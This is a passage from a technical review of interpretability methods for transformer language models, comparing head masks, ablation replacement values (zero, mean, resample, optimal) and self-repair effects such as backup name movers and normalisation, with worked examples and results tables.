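Training the mask on the first requirement alone selected ten MLP blocks, mostly in late layers, and only one of them had been in the earlier selection. This mask met the first requirement 93% of the time but the second only 11%. The selected blocks probably carry the finished answer rather than fetch $x$. Changing the requirements used in training can therefore change almost the whole selection.

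Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use switching masks in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* to study how models report changes to their own activations. They add a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of ten token positions, or add nothing, and ask the model which position changed, if any. One mask copies head outputs from a run with an added vector into a normal run, and training selects the 32 heads that most encourage the model to report a change. A second mask copies outputs in the opposite direction, and training selects 32 heads that suppress the report.

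In all three models tested, which had 4 to 12 billion parameters, both masks had more effect than random sets of 32 heads from the same layers. The two masks shared 18 heads in the Qwen and Gemma models and 16 in the LLaMA model. Two random selections would share about 5 heads in Qwen and 8 in the other two. The heads that can start a report therefore overlap with those that can stop one, but only about half are the same.

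Switching avoids feeding later layers an artificial zero, but it can only find heads whose output differs between the two runs. Swapping a head whose output is the same in both has no effect, even if the model needs that head.

### One sufficient set among several

If a frozen model still does the task with most of its gates closed, the remaining heads are sufficient as long as the rest of the network is in place. Other sets of heads may work just as well.

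Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for such alternatives. They put gates on the roughly 32,500 connections between GPT-2's components instead of on whole heads. After finding one set of connections that solved the IOI task, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing those connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and with either one the model preferred the right name every time. The sets shared only 96 connections. The paper describes this as close to chance, although two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

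Repeating the search 20 times without the penalty gave sets that averaged 987 connections and had 20 in common. This is more overlap than chance would produce, since 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly share no connections, but Chen, Jin and colleagues take it as evidence against a common core. Closing the first of the two sets leaves 93% of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, no better than guessing. Either the few connections the two sets share are crucial, or the second set works only when thousands of other connections are closed.

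Intersecting many sets left just three connections, which gave 86.7% accuracy with everything else closed. They lead from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, a type of head that normally makes the right answer less likely.

A likely explanation is that the head's queries and keys receive no input, so it attends equally to every position and lowers the logit of every name in the sentence. "John" occurs twice, so its logit is lowered more, leaving "Mary" with the higher one. If so, training the mask has produced a way to solve the task that the intact model doesn't appear to use.

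Removing these three connections from the sets found earlier lowered accuracy to 52.3%. But when the sentences all had the same word order, the search found accurate sets without them, perhaps because the task had become easier. If Mary always comes first, a model can repeat the first name without using the fact that John occurs twice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that circuits found on one variant of a task carried over to another in fewer than half of the pairs it tested.

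The training loss also affects how similar the masks are. With another search method, the two least similar sets for the IOI task shared 6% of their combined connections when the loss depended only on the task's answer. When the loss required the model's whole output distribution to stay the same, they shared 34%. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* attributes the greater agreement to connections that preserve output unrelated to the task. One could also argue that a loss based only on the answer allows solutions that the intact model doesn't use.

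The Llama 3 results show that masks on heads can vary greatly between runs, even though a model has far fewer heads than connections and therefore fewer possible masks. The problem may be worse in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews the evidence and notes that the number of valid explanations for a behaviour grows substantially with model size.

A set that is sufficient for a task also may not be specific to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that ablating one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, so masks on heads alone might be more specific.

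One mask that keeps a head's gate open isn't enough to show that the model needs that head. Repeating the fit with other seeds shows how often the gate stays open. A more direct test is to hold that gate at 0 and refit the others. If the model still does the task, it can work without the head, at least with the other gates set this way.

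## Zero compared with other replacement values

A closed gate puts zero in the place of a head's output, but an experimenter can put other values there. With a gate $g_h$ and a replacement $\tilde r_i^h$, the layer writes

$$a_i = b_O + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\left[\,g_h\, r_i^h + (1-g_h)\,\tilde r_i^h\,\right]$$

into the residual stream. An open gate passes the head's normal result $r_i^h$, as before, and a closed gate passes the replacement. Setting the replacement to zero gives back the formula of Michel and colleagues, which Keng and Sun and Huang still use in 2026. The switching masks of Davies and colleagues have the same form, with the head's output on another prompt as the replacement.

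### Five replacements and the data they need

Let $r(x)$ be the head's result on input $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset.

| Ablation | Replacement on input $x$ | What the experimenter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Only the test inputs |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[r(X')]$ | A sample of inputs to average over |
| Resample | $r(X')$, with $X'$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ independently of $x$ | Other inputs, preferably of similar length |
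| Counterfactual | $r(\pi(x))$ | A matched partner $\pi(x)$ for every input |
| Optimal | $\arg\min_a\, \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\, M(X)\big)$ | A sample of inputs and a training run for each component |

In the last row, $M(X)$ is the intact model's output, $M(X,a)$ is its output with the head's result fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two outputs differ. Li and Janson, who proposed optimal ablation, use the KL divergence for $\mathcal{L}$. No formula gives the best constant, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

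Each method involves choices that the formulas leave out. Li and Janson's version of zero ablation does not zero the first token position, which holds the same padding token in every prompt, so it differs slightly from a gate closed at every position. For mean ablation, they averaged each position separately over 20,000 prompts. IOI prompts vary in length, and only the longest reaches the last position. An average there would be that prompt's own output, which would reveal the input that the ablation was supposed to hide, so they pooled the later positions.

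Resampling has a similar problem with alignment. If the two prompts have different sentence structures, the head's output at a verb in one may replace its output at a name in the other. Li and Janson found that resampling did much more damage on IOI, which has several templates, than on Greater-Than, which has one. In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year.

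Counterfactual ablation avoids the misalignment by changing only a few tokens. For IOI, the partner prompt has unrelated names. For Greater-Than, its first year ends in 01, so any later year is a valid answer. But such pairs don't exist for every behaviour. For example, pairing "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of" to study the word "not" moves everything after the extra word by one position. Because the two prompts share most of their words, the replacement also depends on the current input and keeps some of the head's information.

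Papers don't always use these names in the same way. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) use "random ablation" to mean replacing a head's output with that of another randomly chosen head. The original head may never produce such a value, whereas resampling uses a value that the same head produced on another input.

### A head whose output hardly varies

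Suppose a head outputs a single number, 5.0 on half the inputs and 5.2 on the rest, so that only the difference of 0.2 carries information about the input. Replacing the output with its mean gives 5.1, which the head never produces but which is close to both normal values. Resampling gives 5.0 or 5.2, both of which the later layers often receive, but half the time it gives the wrong one for the input. Zero is far outside the normal range, 25 times as far from 5.0 as 5.2 is.

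Suppose performance drops by 100 times the squared distance between the replacement value and the head's normal output.

| Replacement | Loss when the head would output 5.0 | Loss when it would output 5.2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2,500 | 2,704 | 2,602 |
| Mean, 5.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled, 5.0 or 5.2 | 0 or 4 | 0 or 4 | 2 |

None of the three replacements contains information about the current input, yet zero makes the head look 2,602 times as important as the mean does. This is because the head's output varies around a constant of about 5, which later layers adapted to during training. Mean ablation removes only the variation, while zero ablation also removes the constant.

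In this example, the mean is also the optimal constant. Li and Janson show that this is true whenever the model's output is a linear function of the head's result and the loss is a squared distance. The later layers of a transformer are far from linear, so the best constant for a real head can differ noticeably from its mean.

GPT-2's value bias adds a constant to each head's output, and software can assign that constant to either the head or the layer. Zero-ablating the same head can therefore give slightly different results in different software. Mean and resample ablation avoid this problem because moving the constant from the head to the layer shifts the head's normal output and its replacement by the same amount.

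Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, examined the individual numbers that attention heads produce, which they call neurons, in four models: two language models that predict the next token, one that fills in missing words, and one that classifies images. Most neurons had values spread roughly symmetrically around zero, but a minority were centred elsewhere or had two peaks.

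Zero and mean ablation had similar effects when Pochinkov and colleagues ablated a random half of the attention neurons. Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time when intact, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. Setting each neuron to its most common value, which they call peak ablation, did slightly better at 51.3%. Resampling lowered accuracy to between 18% and 27%, but the resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so values from ordinary prompts might have done less damage. The ablated neurons were also spread across the whole model, so the experiment could easily miss a few heads for which zero is a very unusual value.

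### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the current input, while spoofing inserts misleading information. A spoofed value may make the model treat the input as a different one. It may also conflict with the output of other components, producing a combination that never occurred in training and that later layers handle badly.

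One example of the difference is a model that relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information is removed, the model should give each answer a probability of one half, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats. If the component instead receives its value from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

The same contrast occurs in a test that asked Pythia 2.8B, a language model, which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation reduced its accuracy to 33%, which is chance level. Resampling reduced it to 0%, because the inserted values pointed to a different sport. A reader who saw only the 0% might overestimate how much the ablated components contributed.

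In the 5.0 and 5.2 example, deletion adds 1 to the loss with any replacement. Spoofing adds another 1 if the replacement is resampled and 2,601 if it is zero.

Researchers often object that zero takes the model "out of distribution", into a state it never reached in training. Li and Janson consider this objection imprecise, since almost any change to one component creates a combination of activations the model has never produced. An unfamiliar value does no harm if later layers treat it like a normal one, and a familiar value can still distort their output, as in the sports test.

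### Why the optimal constant gives the smallest drop

Li and Janson prove that no replacement independent of the input can give a smaller drop than the optimal constant. The proof is short. Let $A$ be the replacement, which may be fixed or random, and let

$$\ell(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\, M(X)\big)$$

be the average loss when the head's result is fixed at $a$. Because $A$ is independent of the input, learning that $A$ took the value $a$ says nothing about which input the model is processing. The average loss in those cases is therefore just $\ell(a)$, and the average over all values of $A$ is

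$$\mathbb{E}_A\,[\ell(A)] \;\geq\; \min_a \ell(a) = \ell(a^*).$$

The inequality holds because an average can't be smaller than the smallest value being averaged. Zero and mean ablation use a constant $A$, while resampling makes it random.

Replacing a head's output with the optimal constant removes as much information about the input as replacing it with zero, the mean or a resampled value. Li and Janson argue that if one of those other values causes a larger drop in performance, the excess must come from spoofing. The drop with the optimal constant may still include some spoofing, because a head that always outputs a strong, specific signal may have no value that later layers would treat as an absence of information.

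The guarantee applies only to the dataset and loss used to choose the constant. Another replacement could do less harm when measured by accuracy or on a different kind of text. Counterfactual ablation can also give a smaller drop, because its replacement depends on the input. Gradient descent only approximates the best constant, but if it finds any constant that does less harm than zero, some of the drop measured with zero was due to spoofing.

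### How much the drops differ on IOI

Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task, ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks separately. One method was counterfactual mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over the partner prompts.

| Ablation | Average drop (KL divergence) | Optimal drop as a share of this one, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
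|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation causes a drop about nine times as large as optimal ablation does, while resampling causes one nearly six times as large and mean ablation one three times as large. By Li and Janson's argument, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the typical drop from zero ablation on this task and 67% of the typical drop from mean ablation.

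Besides changing the size of the drops, the replacement value changes the components' order of importance, which the last column compares. Zero ablation's ranking has a correlation of only 0.590 with the counterfactual one, so a researcher looking for the most important heads could get a different list from each method. The correlation is considerably higher for mean and resample ablation, and highest for optimal ablation.

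Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the benchmark because it changes little of the prompt and so should cause little spoofing. This is a reasonable choice, but a high correlation shows only that the two methods agree. For the median component, the optimal drop is 88.9% of the counterfactual drop, but the average counterfactual drop is more than eight times the average optimal one. A small number of components must account for most of that gap, and the two methods give very different estimates of how much the model relies on them.

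### Does the tuned constant do the work itself?

One objection to optimal ablation is that it trains the replacement value. With no constraint on that value, gradient descent might find one that makes the rest of the model do the task in a new way. Performance would then drop only slightly even though the intact model relies on the head.

A constant trained to replace a head's output is the same for every input, so it can't indicate that the answer is Mary in one sentence and John in the next. The loss measures distance from the intact model's output, so solving the task more accurately than the intact model doesn't improve the ablated model's score. A constant could still help on an unbalanced dataset. If the intact model answers "yes" to 90% of the questions, a constant that favours "yes" will preserve most of its answers.

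Li and Janson tested the objection with circuits, where the risk is greater because thousands of connections receive tuned values at once. If tuning could produce the behaviour from arbitrary connections, random circuits should do almost as well as carefully chosen ones. On IOI, random circuits of 400 to 500 connections had an average loss of 2.723, compared with 0.176 for a circuit chosen by optimisation. On Greater-Than, the losses were 0.900 and 0.029. The random IOI circuits did better with tuned values than with mean ablation, which gave a loss of 4.529, but they were still much worse than the optimised circuit.

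To save computation, Li and Janson tuned the constants in this test for 200 steps instead of the usual 10,000. A smaller check suggested that more training would have made little difference to the random circuits. The test makes it unlikely that constants alone can create the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out that the constants activate dormant mechanisms. Li and Janson concede this, but think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms for a complex task, since they would waste capacity. That argument is weaker for IOI, where researchers have already found several sets of connections that can each do the task.

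An optimal drop is therefore best read as a lower limit on how much the intact model relies on a head. It measures how much performance the model would lose without the head's information if the replacement were as harmless as possible.

### How the replacement changes the evaluation of a circuit

The choice of replacement matters more when a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit to test whether the circuit is sufficient. Wang and colleagues ran this test on their IOI circuit and found that it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, repeated the evaluation with other methods and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means that the isolated circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, and a score above 100% means that it favored the right name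 by a larger margin than the full model does.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing outputs with their average over prompts with three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues got lower scores when they used outputs from individual prompts of this kind instead. With mean ablation, the score rose with the number of prompts averaged. One likely reason is that an average over only a few prompts still contains traces of their names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers.

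Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when the ablation also respected the circuit's token positions. Ablating at every position lowered the scores. Even with the method fixed, scores varied greatly between prompts, so the 87% is an average, and the score on a typical prompt may be far from it.

Li and Janson's results show that the replacement also affects how efficient a circuit looks. With optimal ablation, the best circuit they found of the same size as Wang and colleagues' hand-built one had a loss only 29% lower. With the other methods, optimised circuits with fewer connections had losses 84–85% lower, so the hand-built circuit looked much further from the best possible for its size.

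Miller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each replacement preserves. Mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the dataset but preserve information that stays the same. The researchers demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program, so its mechanism is known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its heads requires each token's position, which it reads directly from the input.

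The positions are the same in every text, so resampling the connection from the input to this head has no effect. Zeroing the connection removes the position information, and the model fails. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, although the model and the task are the same.

This difference had already distorted an evaluation of three automatic methods for finding circuits. The methods used resample ablation or an approximation of it, but the evaluators compared their results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three appeared to miss parts of it. When Miller and colleagues instead compared the results with the circuit that resample ablation requires, and made all the methods ablate connections rather than whole components, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

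For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the researcher takes it for granted that a name comes next and wants to know how the model picks the right one. That advice assumes that the mean comes from IOI prompts, all of which call for a name. A mean over ordinary web text would remove most of the signal that a name is due, so a description of mean ablation is incomplete unless it names the dataset.

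### Cases where zero and the mean agree or disagree

Zero and mean ablation agree closely in some recent tests. Bair and colleagues used both methods to remove the five most important maths heads from Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K scores fell by 36.3 points with mean ablation and 40.6 with zero ablation, and scores on a simpler arithmetic test fell by 55.4 and 60.2 points respectively. These differences between the methods are small relative to the variation between samples of test questions. The average on general language tests fell by 1.0 point with either method. The model therefore relies on what varies in these heads' output. The comparison doesn't cover the universal heads, so the doubt about their score drops under zero ablation remains.

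*Beyond Importance* (2026) compared zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping in outputs from other prompts, on a factual recall task in GPT-2 small. The paper describes mean ablation as the gentler way to delete a component. Among 24 groups of components, the first MLP block ranked highest with all three methods. Agreement about the top group is weaker evidence than agreement about the whole ranking, where Li and Janson found disagreement.

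A small 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows how much the two methods can differ. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature in layer 12 responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. The experimenter ablated heads in that layer and measured how the feature's activation changed.

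| Head in layer 12 | Change with zero ablation | Change with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Head 3 appears to drive the feature under zero ablation, but mean-ablating it doesn't reduce the feature at all. However, ablating head 6 lowered a different feature by about 30% with either method.

The experimenter concluded that the apparent link between head 3 and the feature had disappeared. But the mean came from the same 2,000 artificial sequences used in the test, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 signals a repetition in all of them, its average output contains that signal too, and mean ablation would leave most of it in place. Head 3 could therefore still be driving the feature. Using an average over text without repetitions would help settle the question, as would resampling from such text, which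 the experimenter didn't try.

This spare-time project, run on one consumer graphics card, tested one layer of one model, and its percentages come from a single run. It is good evidence that the two methods can give opposite results, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### Changing only the attention pattern

An experimenter can also leave a head's values alone and change only where it attends. The replacement is then

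$$\tilde r_i = \sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\, v_j$$

with new attention weights $\tilde A_{ij}$ and the usual values. Some researchers impose a pattern with a known meaning. Li and Janson cite a study that makes a head attend to the previous token. Others spread the attention equally over all available positions, which is also the effect of setting a head's queries to zero.

Making a head attend equally to all positions tests whether the model needs it to attend more to some positions than others, but the head's output still carries information about the input. Suppose a head reads two positions with values 1 and 5 and gives the second 90% of its attention. Its output is normally 4.6, and equal attention changes it to 3. If the second value were 9, equal attention would give 5 instead.

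In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) used equal attention to study how models continue a number sequence correctly when some of the numbers are wrong. They trained a small transformer with ten layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks, then applied equal attention to four, six or all eight heads in one layer at a time. Averaged over the layers, accuracy stayed close to that of the unedited model. They conclude that recovery doesn't depend on any particular group of heads within a layer.

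The method is called mean ablation, but it averages over positions in the current text rather than over a dataset. Even with all eight heads edited, the layer still passes on a blend of values from the sequence. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the model can usually recover without selective attention in any one layer. Averaging the results over layers could also hide serious damage from editing a single layer.

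*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* reuses the attention weights from an intact run but still removes the selected head's output entirely, so its edit is different from replacing that output with another value.

### The case for zero

Despite these problems, zero has advantages that no other replacement shares. It needs no dataset, no matched prompts and no training, so two researchers with the same model and software will use the same value. Kadem and Zheng call zeroing a clear test of necessity because it removes the head's contribution completely. They present mean ablation as only a partial remedy for the risk of unusual activations.

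Setting a head's output to zero also has the same effect as deleting the head. If the goal is a smaller model, the measurement should therefore include the damage from the missing constant. An engineer can avoid some of that damage by replacing the head's output with one constant for all positions. Multiplying this constant by the head's block of $W_O$ gives a fixed vector, which the engineer can add to the layer's output bias before deleting the head's weights. Li and Janson note that some pruning methods for other networks already train a constant to replace a removed part. Resampled and counterfactual values don't allow this, since they require running the head on another input.

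For interpretability, setting a head's output to zero tests whether a behaviour survives with nothing in the head's place. Zeroing also removes any constant the head supplies, which may be part of how the model works. For example, if a head's steady output marks the text as French for later layers, replacing that output with its average over French text will preserve the signal, and the head will appear to do nothing. Zero ablation will show a drop in performance, but it can't show how much of the drop comes from losing the signal and how much from feeding later layers an unusual value.

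Training with dropout, which sets random activations to zero at each step, can make zero less unusual for a network by teaching later layers to treat it as missing information. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation would measure deletion accurately if training had dropped the components under test. But such training also encourages redundancy, with many components doing the same work, which makes it harder to find out what any one of them does. Dropout also can't help with a model already trained without it, because retraining would produce a different model.

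Li and Janson's proof also makes small zero drops more informative than large ones. The optimal drop can't exceed the zero drop on the same data and loss, so it must be small whenever the zero drop is small, whereas a large zero drop may be mostly spoofing. A researcher can therefore screen all the heads with zero ablation, which takes little compute, and use the more compute-intensive replacements only on heads that show a large drop.

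## Why a needed head can be removed with little loss

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, three name mover heads copy the right name, such as "Mary", to the output. On the prompts used in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the intact model's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong name by 2.57. Closing the gates of all three name movers lowers this margin by only 0.28, which would make them look unimportant to anyone who didn't know the circuit. The margin falls so little because eight other heads, the backup name movers, change their output when the three are off. Together, the backups add 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 when the name movers are off.

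Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in 2022, when they removed the name movers from the circuit they had traced. As with the earlier pair, either group suffices, but the name movers normally perform most of the shared function, and the backup heads take over when the name movers fail.

The drop of 0.28 measures how well the model performs without the name movers. It is a poor measure of what they contribute when present, so researchers use separate terms for the two quantities.

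### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Let $z$ be the final residual stream at the last position, $S$ the number that the final normalisation divides it by, and $u$ the unembedding vector of the right token. Leaving aside constants, the token's logit is $z \cdot u / S$. Because $z$ is a sum of component outputs, the logit is a sum too, and the term that comes from head $h$ is the head's direct effect:

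$$\mathrm{DE}_h = \frac{(W_O^h r^h) \cdot u}{S}$$

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect instead. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes measuring the direct and total effects as versions of the same intervention, which replaces the component's output. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter also holds every other component at its output from the intact run, while for the total effect the others are free to respond.

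Only components that write at the last position can directly affect the prediction made there. The IOI heads that detect the second "John" therefore influence the answer only through later heads.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_h$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit and ablation reduces this to zero. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it falls by 0.8, the formula gives −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components work worse than before. The formula measures only the net effect, so repair in one place and breakage in another can cancel.

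A rise in the backup heads' direct effect doesn't prove that the rise preserves the margin. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested this by removing the name movers and freezing the backup heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that they still made their usual contribution but couldn't respond to the removal. The margin fell by 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backup heads could respond.

That further loss is only about half of the 1.11 rise in the backups' direct effect. Other components probably responded as well. For example, when the backups write less of "Mary", the negative name movers may have less to suppress.

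### From whole layers to single heads

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they resampled the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at a time and recorded how this changed every later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer.

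McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose an input they may depend on. In two examples, removing one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

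Late MLP layers responded differently. They lowered the logit of the top answer in the intact model, and lowered it less after an attention layer was removed. The paper uses a toy model to distinguish this response, called erasure, from a true backup. The model's output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the component under test, with normal value $u$, and $f$ is everything that responds to it.

| | Intact: $x$, $f$, $y$ | $x$ removed: $x$, $f$, $y$ |
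|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $u$, $-u$, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Backup | $u$, 0, $u$ | 0, $u$, $u$ |

Removing $x$ leaves the output unchanged and raises $f$ by exactly $u$ in both rows, so the change alone can't distinguish erasure from a backup. With erasure, the component's contribution never reached the output, whereas a backup replaces a contribution that did.

In Chinchilla's middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers contributed more after early removals, and MLPs contributed more after later ones. By the time removals reached layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from MLPs erasing less.

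Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training caused GPT-2 to develop backup heads. The effect also appears in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required, although it may strengthen the effect in models that use it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may sometimes break a component and so favor networks that can compensate for the loss.

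Because whole layers are large targets and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, Rushing and Nanda resampled single heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on general text, using a million tokens for most of the models. Each head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so they focused on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair.

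The repair was incomplete on average and varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the correct token's logit rose when the head was removed. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects on many tokens, but these had no clear relation to how much the logit changed when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

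### How normalisation offsets a removal

Some last-layer heads in Pythia models showed self-repair, even though no head or MLP reads their output. The attention and MLP of each layer run side by side in these models, so only the final normalisation could respond to the removal of a last-layer head.

Removing a head changes the final stream from $z$ to $z + \Delta c$ and the scale from $S$ to $S'$. The new logit is

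$$\frac{(z + \Delta c)\cdot u}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{z \cdot u}{S} + \frac{\Delta c \cdot u}{S}\right) = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\mathrm{DE}_h\right)$$

and subtracting the old logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_h.$$

The first term is the change in everything the other components had already contributed, and the second is the expected loss, slightly rescaled. If the logit is 10, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the direct effect falls by 0.5, the first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.31, because the 2% change in scale hides more than a third of the head's direct effect.

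If the ratio were about 1.053, the logit in this example wouldn't fall at all. Removing the head would take away 5% of the logit but also shorten the stream by 5%, so the two losses would cancel. In general, the logit falls only if the head supplied a larger share of the logit than of the stream's length. Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating a last-layer head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head's direct effect was positive.

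The ratio tends to exceed 1 because a head that favours the right token usually writes in a similar direction to the other components that favour it. Taking its output away shortens the stream, and a replacement from an unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length. For another head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio exceeded 1 as follows:

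| Ablation | Share of tokens with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|
| Zero | 100% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Resample | 90.66% |

Rushing and Nanda picked this head because it shows the effect well. For one of the GPT-2 small heads they checked, all three replacements changed the normalisation scale by similar amounts. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding that scale at its value in the intact network.

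How much normalisation matters also depends on the metric. Apart from constants, normalisation multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can't change which token comes first, and it scales the difference between two logits by that factor too. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but only about 0.05 to the IOI margin of 2.57, which is too little to explain why the margin persists when the name movers are removed.

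Across many layers and models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They sometimes describe this as a share of self-repair, but calculated it as a share of the direct effect. They also warn against taking the figure literally. On many tokens the repair from normalisation was larger than the whole direct effect, so they capped each token's share at 100% before averaging. An average of 30% could therefore mean that normalisation restores 30% on every token, or restores everything on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest.

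### Neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to individual MLP neurons, through an effect they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Removing the head takes away 1 but also stops the neuron from subtracting 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

A few neurons often provided much of the compensation for a removed head. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, each neuron ranked among the ten most helpful on at most 16% of the tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layers examined also shifted a little, though these shifts mostly cancelled out.

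Attention heads can behave in the same way. Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of IOI's negative name movers, suppresses a token the model is about to predict if that token has already appeared in the text. When the name movers are removed, earlier components predict "Mary" less strongly, so the head suppresses it less.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain why a model would have heads that take over another head's task. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, each layer improves the model's current prediction of the next token, and several heads can perform a task such as copying a name. The first head to receive the signal for the task performs it and marks it as finished. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal remains and a later head performs the task.

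Two observations fit this hypothesis. The backup name movers copy names in other kinds of text, and they start doing so on IOI prompts if they receive the input that normally goes to the name movers. Neither observation shows that the first head leaves a mark that the task is done, however. Heads that attend to the previous token also don't appear to have substitutes, so the hypothesis may describe only some tasks.

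### Looking for backups after the main heads are gone

To find a head that matters only after others are removed, a researcher has to test it in a model without those others. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the researcher first chooses a main set of heads, such as the three name movers, and then measures the effect of removing each remaining head from the intact model and from the model without the main set. A head's score is the second effect minus the first.

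The effect's size depends on the whole output distribution, not only on the two names. If removing a head changes the logit of token $i$ by $v_i$, and the intact model gives that token probability $p_i$, the size is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

averaged over the prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability. Adding the same amount to every logit contributes nothing to it.

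Subtracting the first effect keeps heads that are always important from ranking above the backups. A head with an effect of 0.50 in both conditions scores 0, while one whose effect rises from 0.01 to 0.30 scores 0.29. For the 141 heads outside the main set, the method needs 283 runs over the prompts, plus the intact run.

A test on IOI compared several scores by how well they ranked the eight known backup heads above the other heads. It used the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random order gives an AUC of 0.5.

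| Score | Model in which it is measured | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head alone | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in a gradient-based score | Both | 0.938 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |
| Correlation of its output size with the name movers' | Intact | 0.93 |

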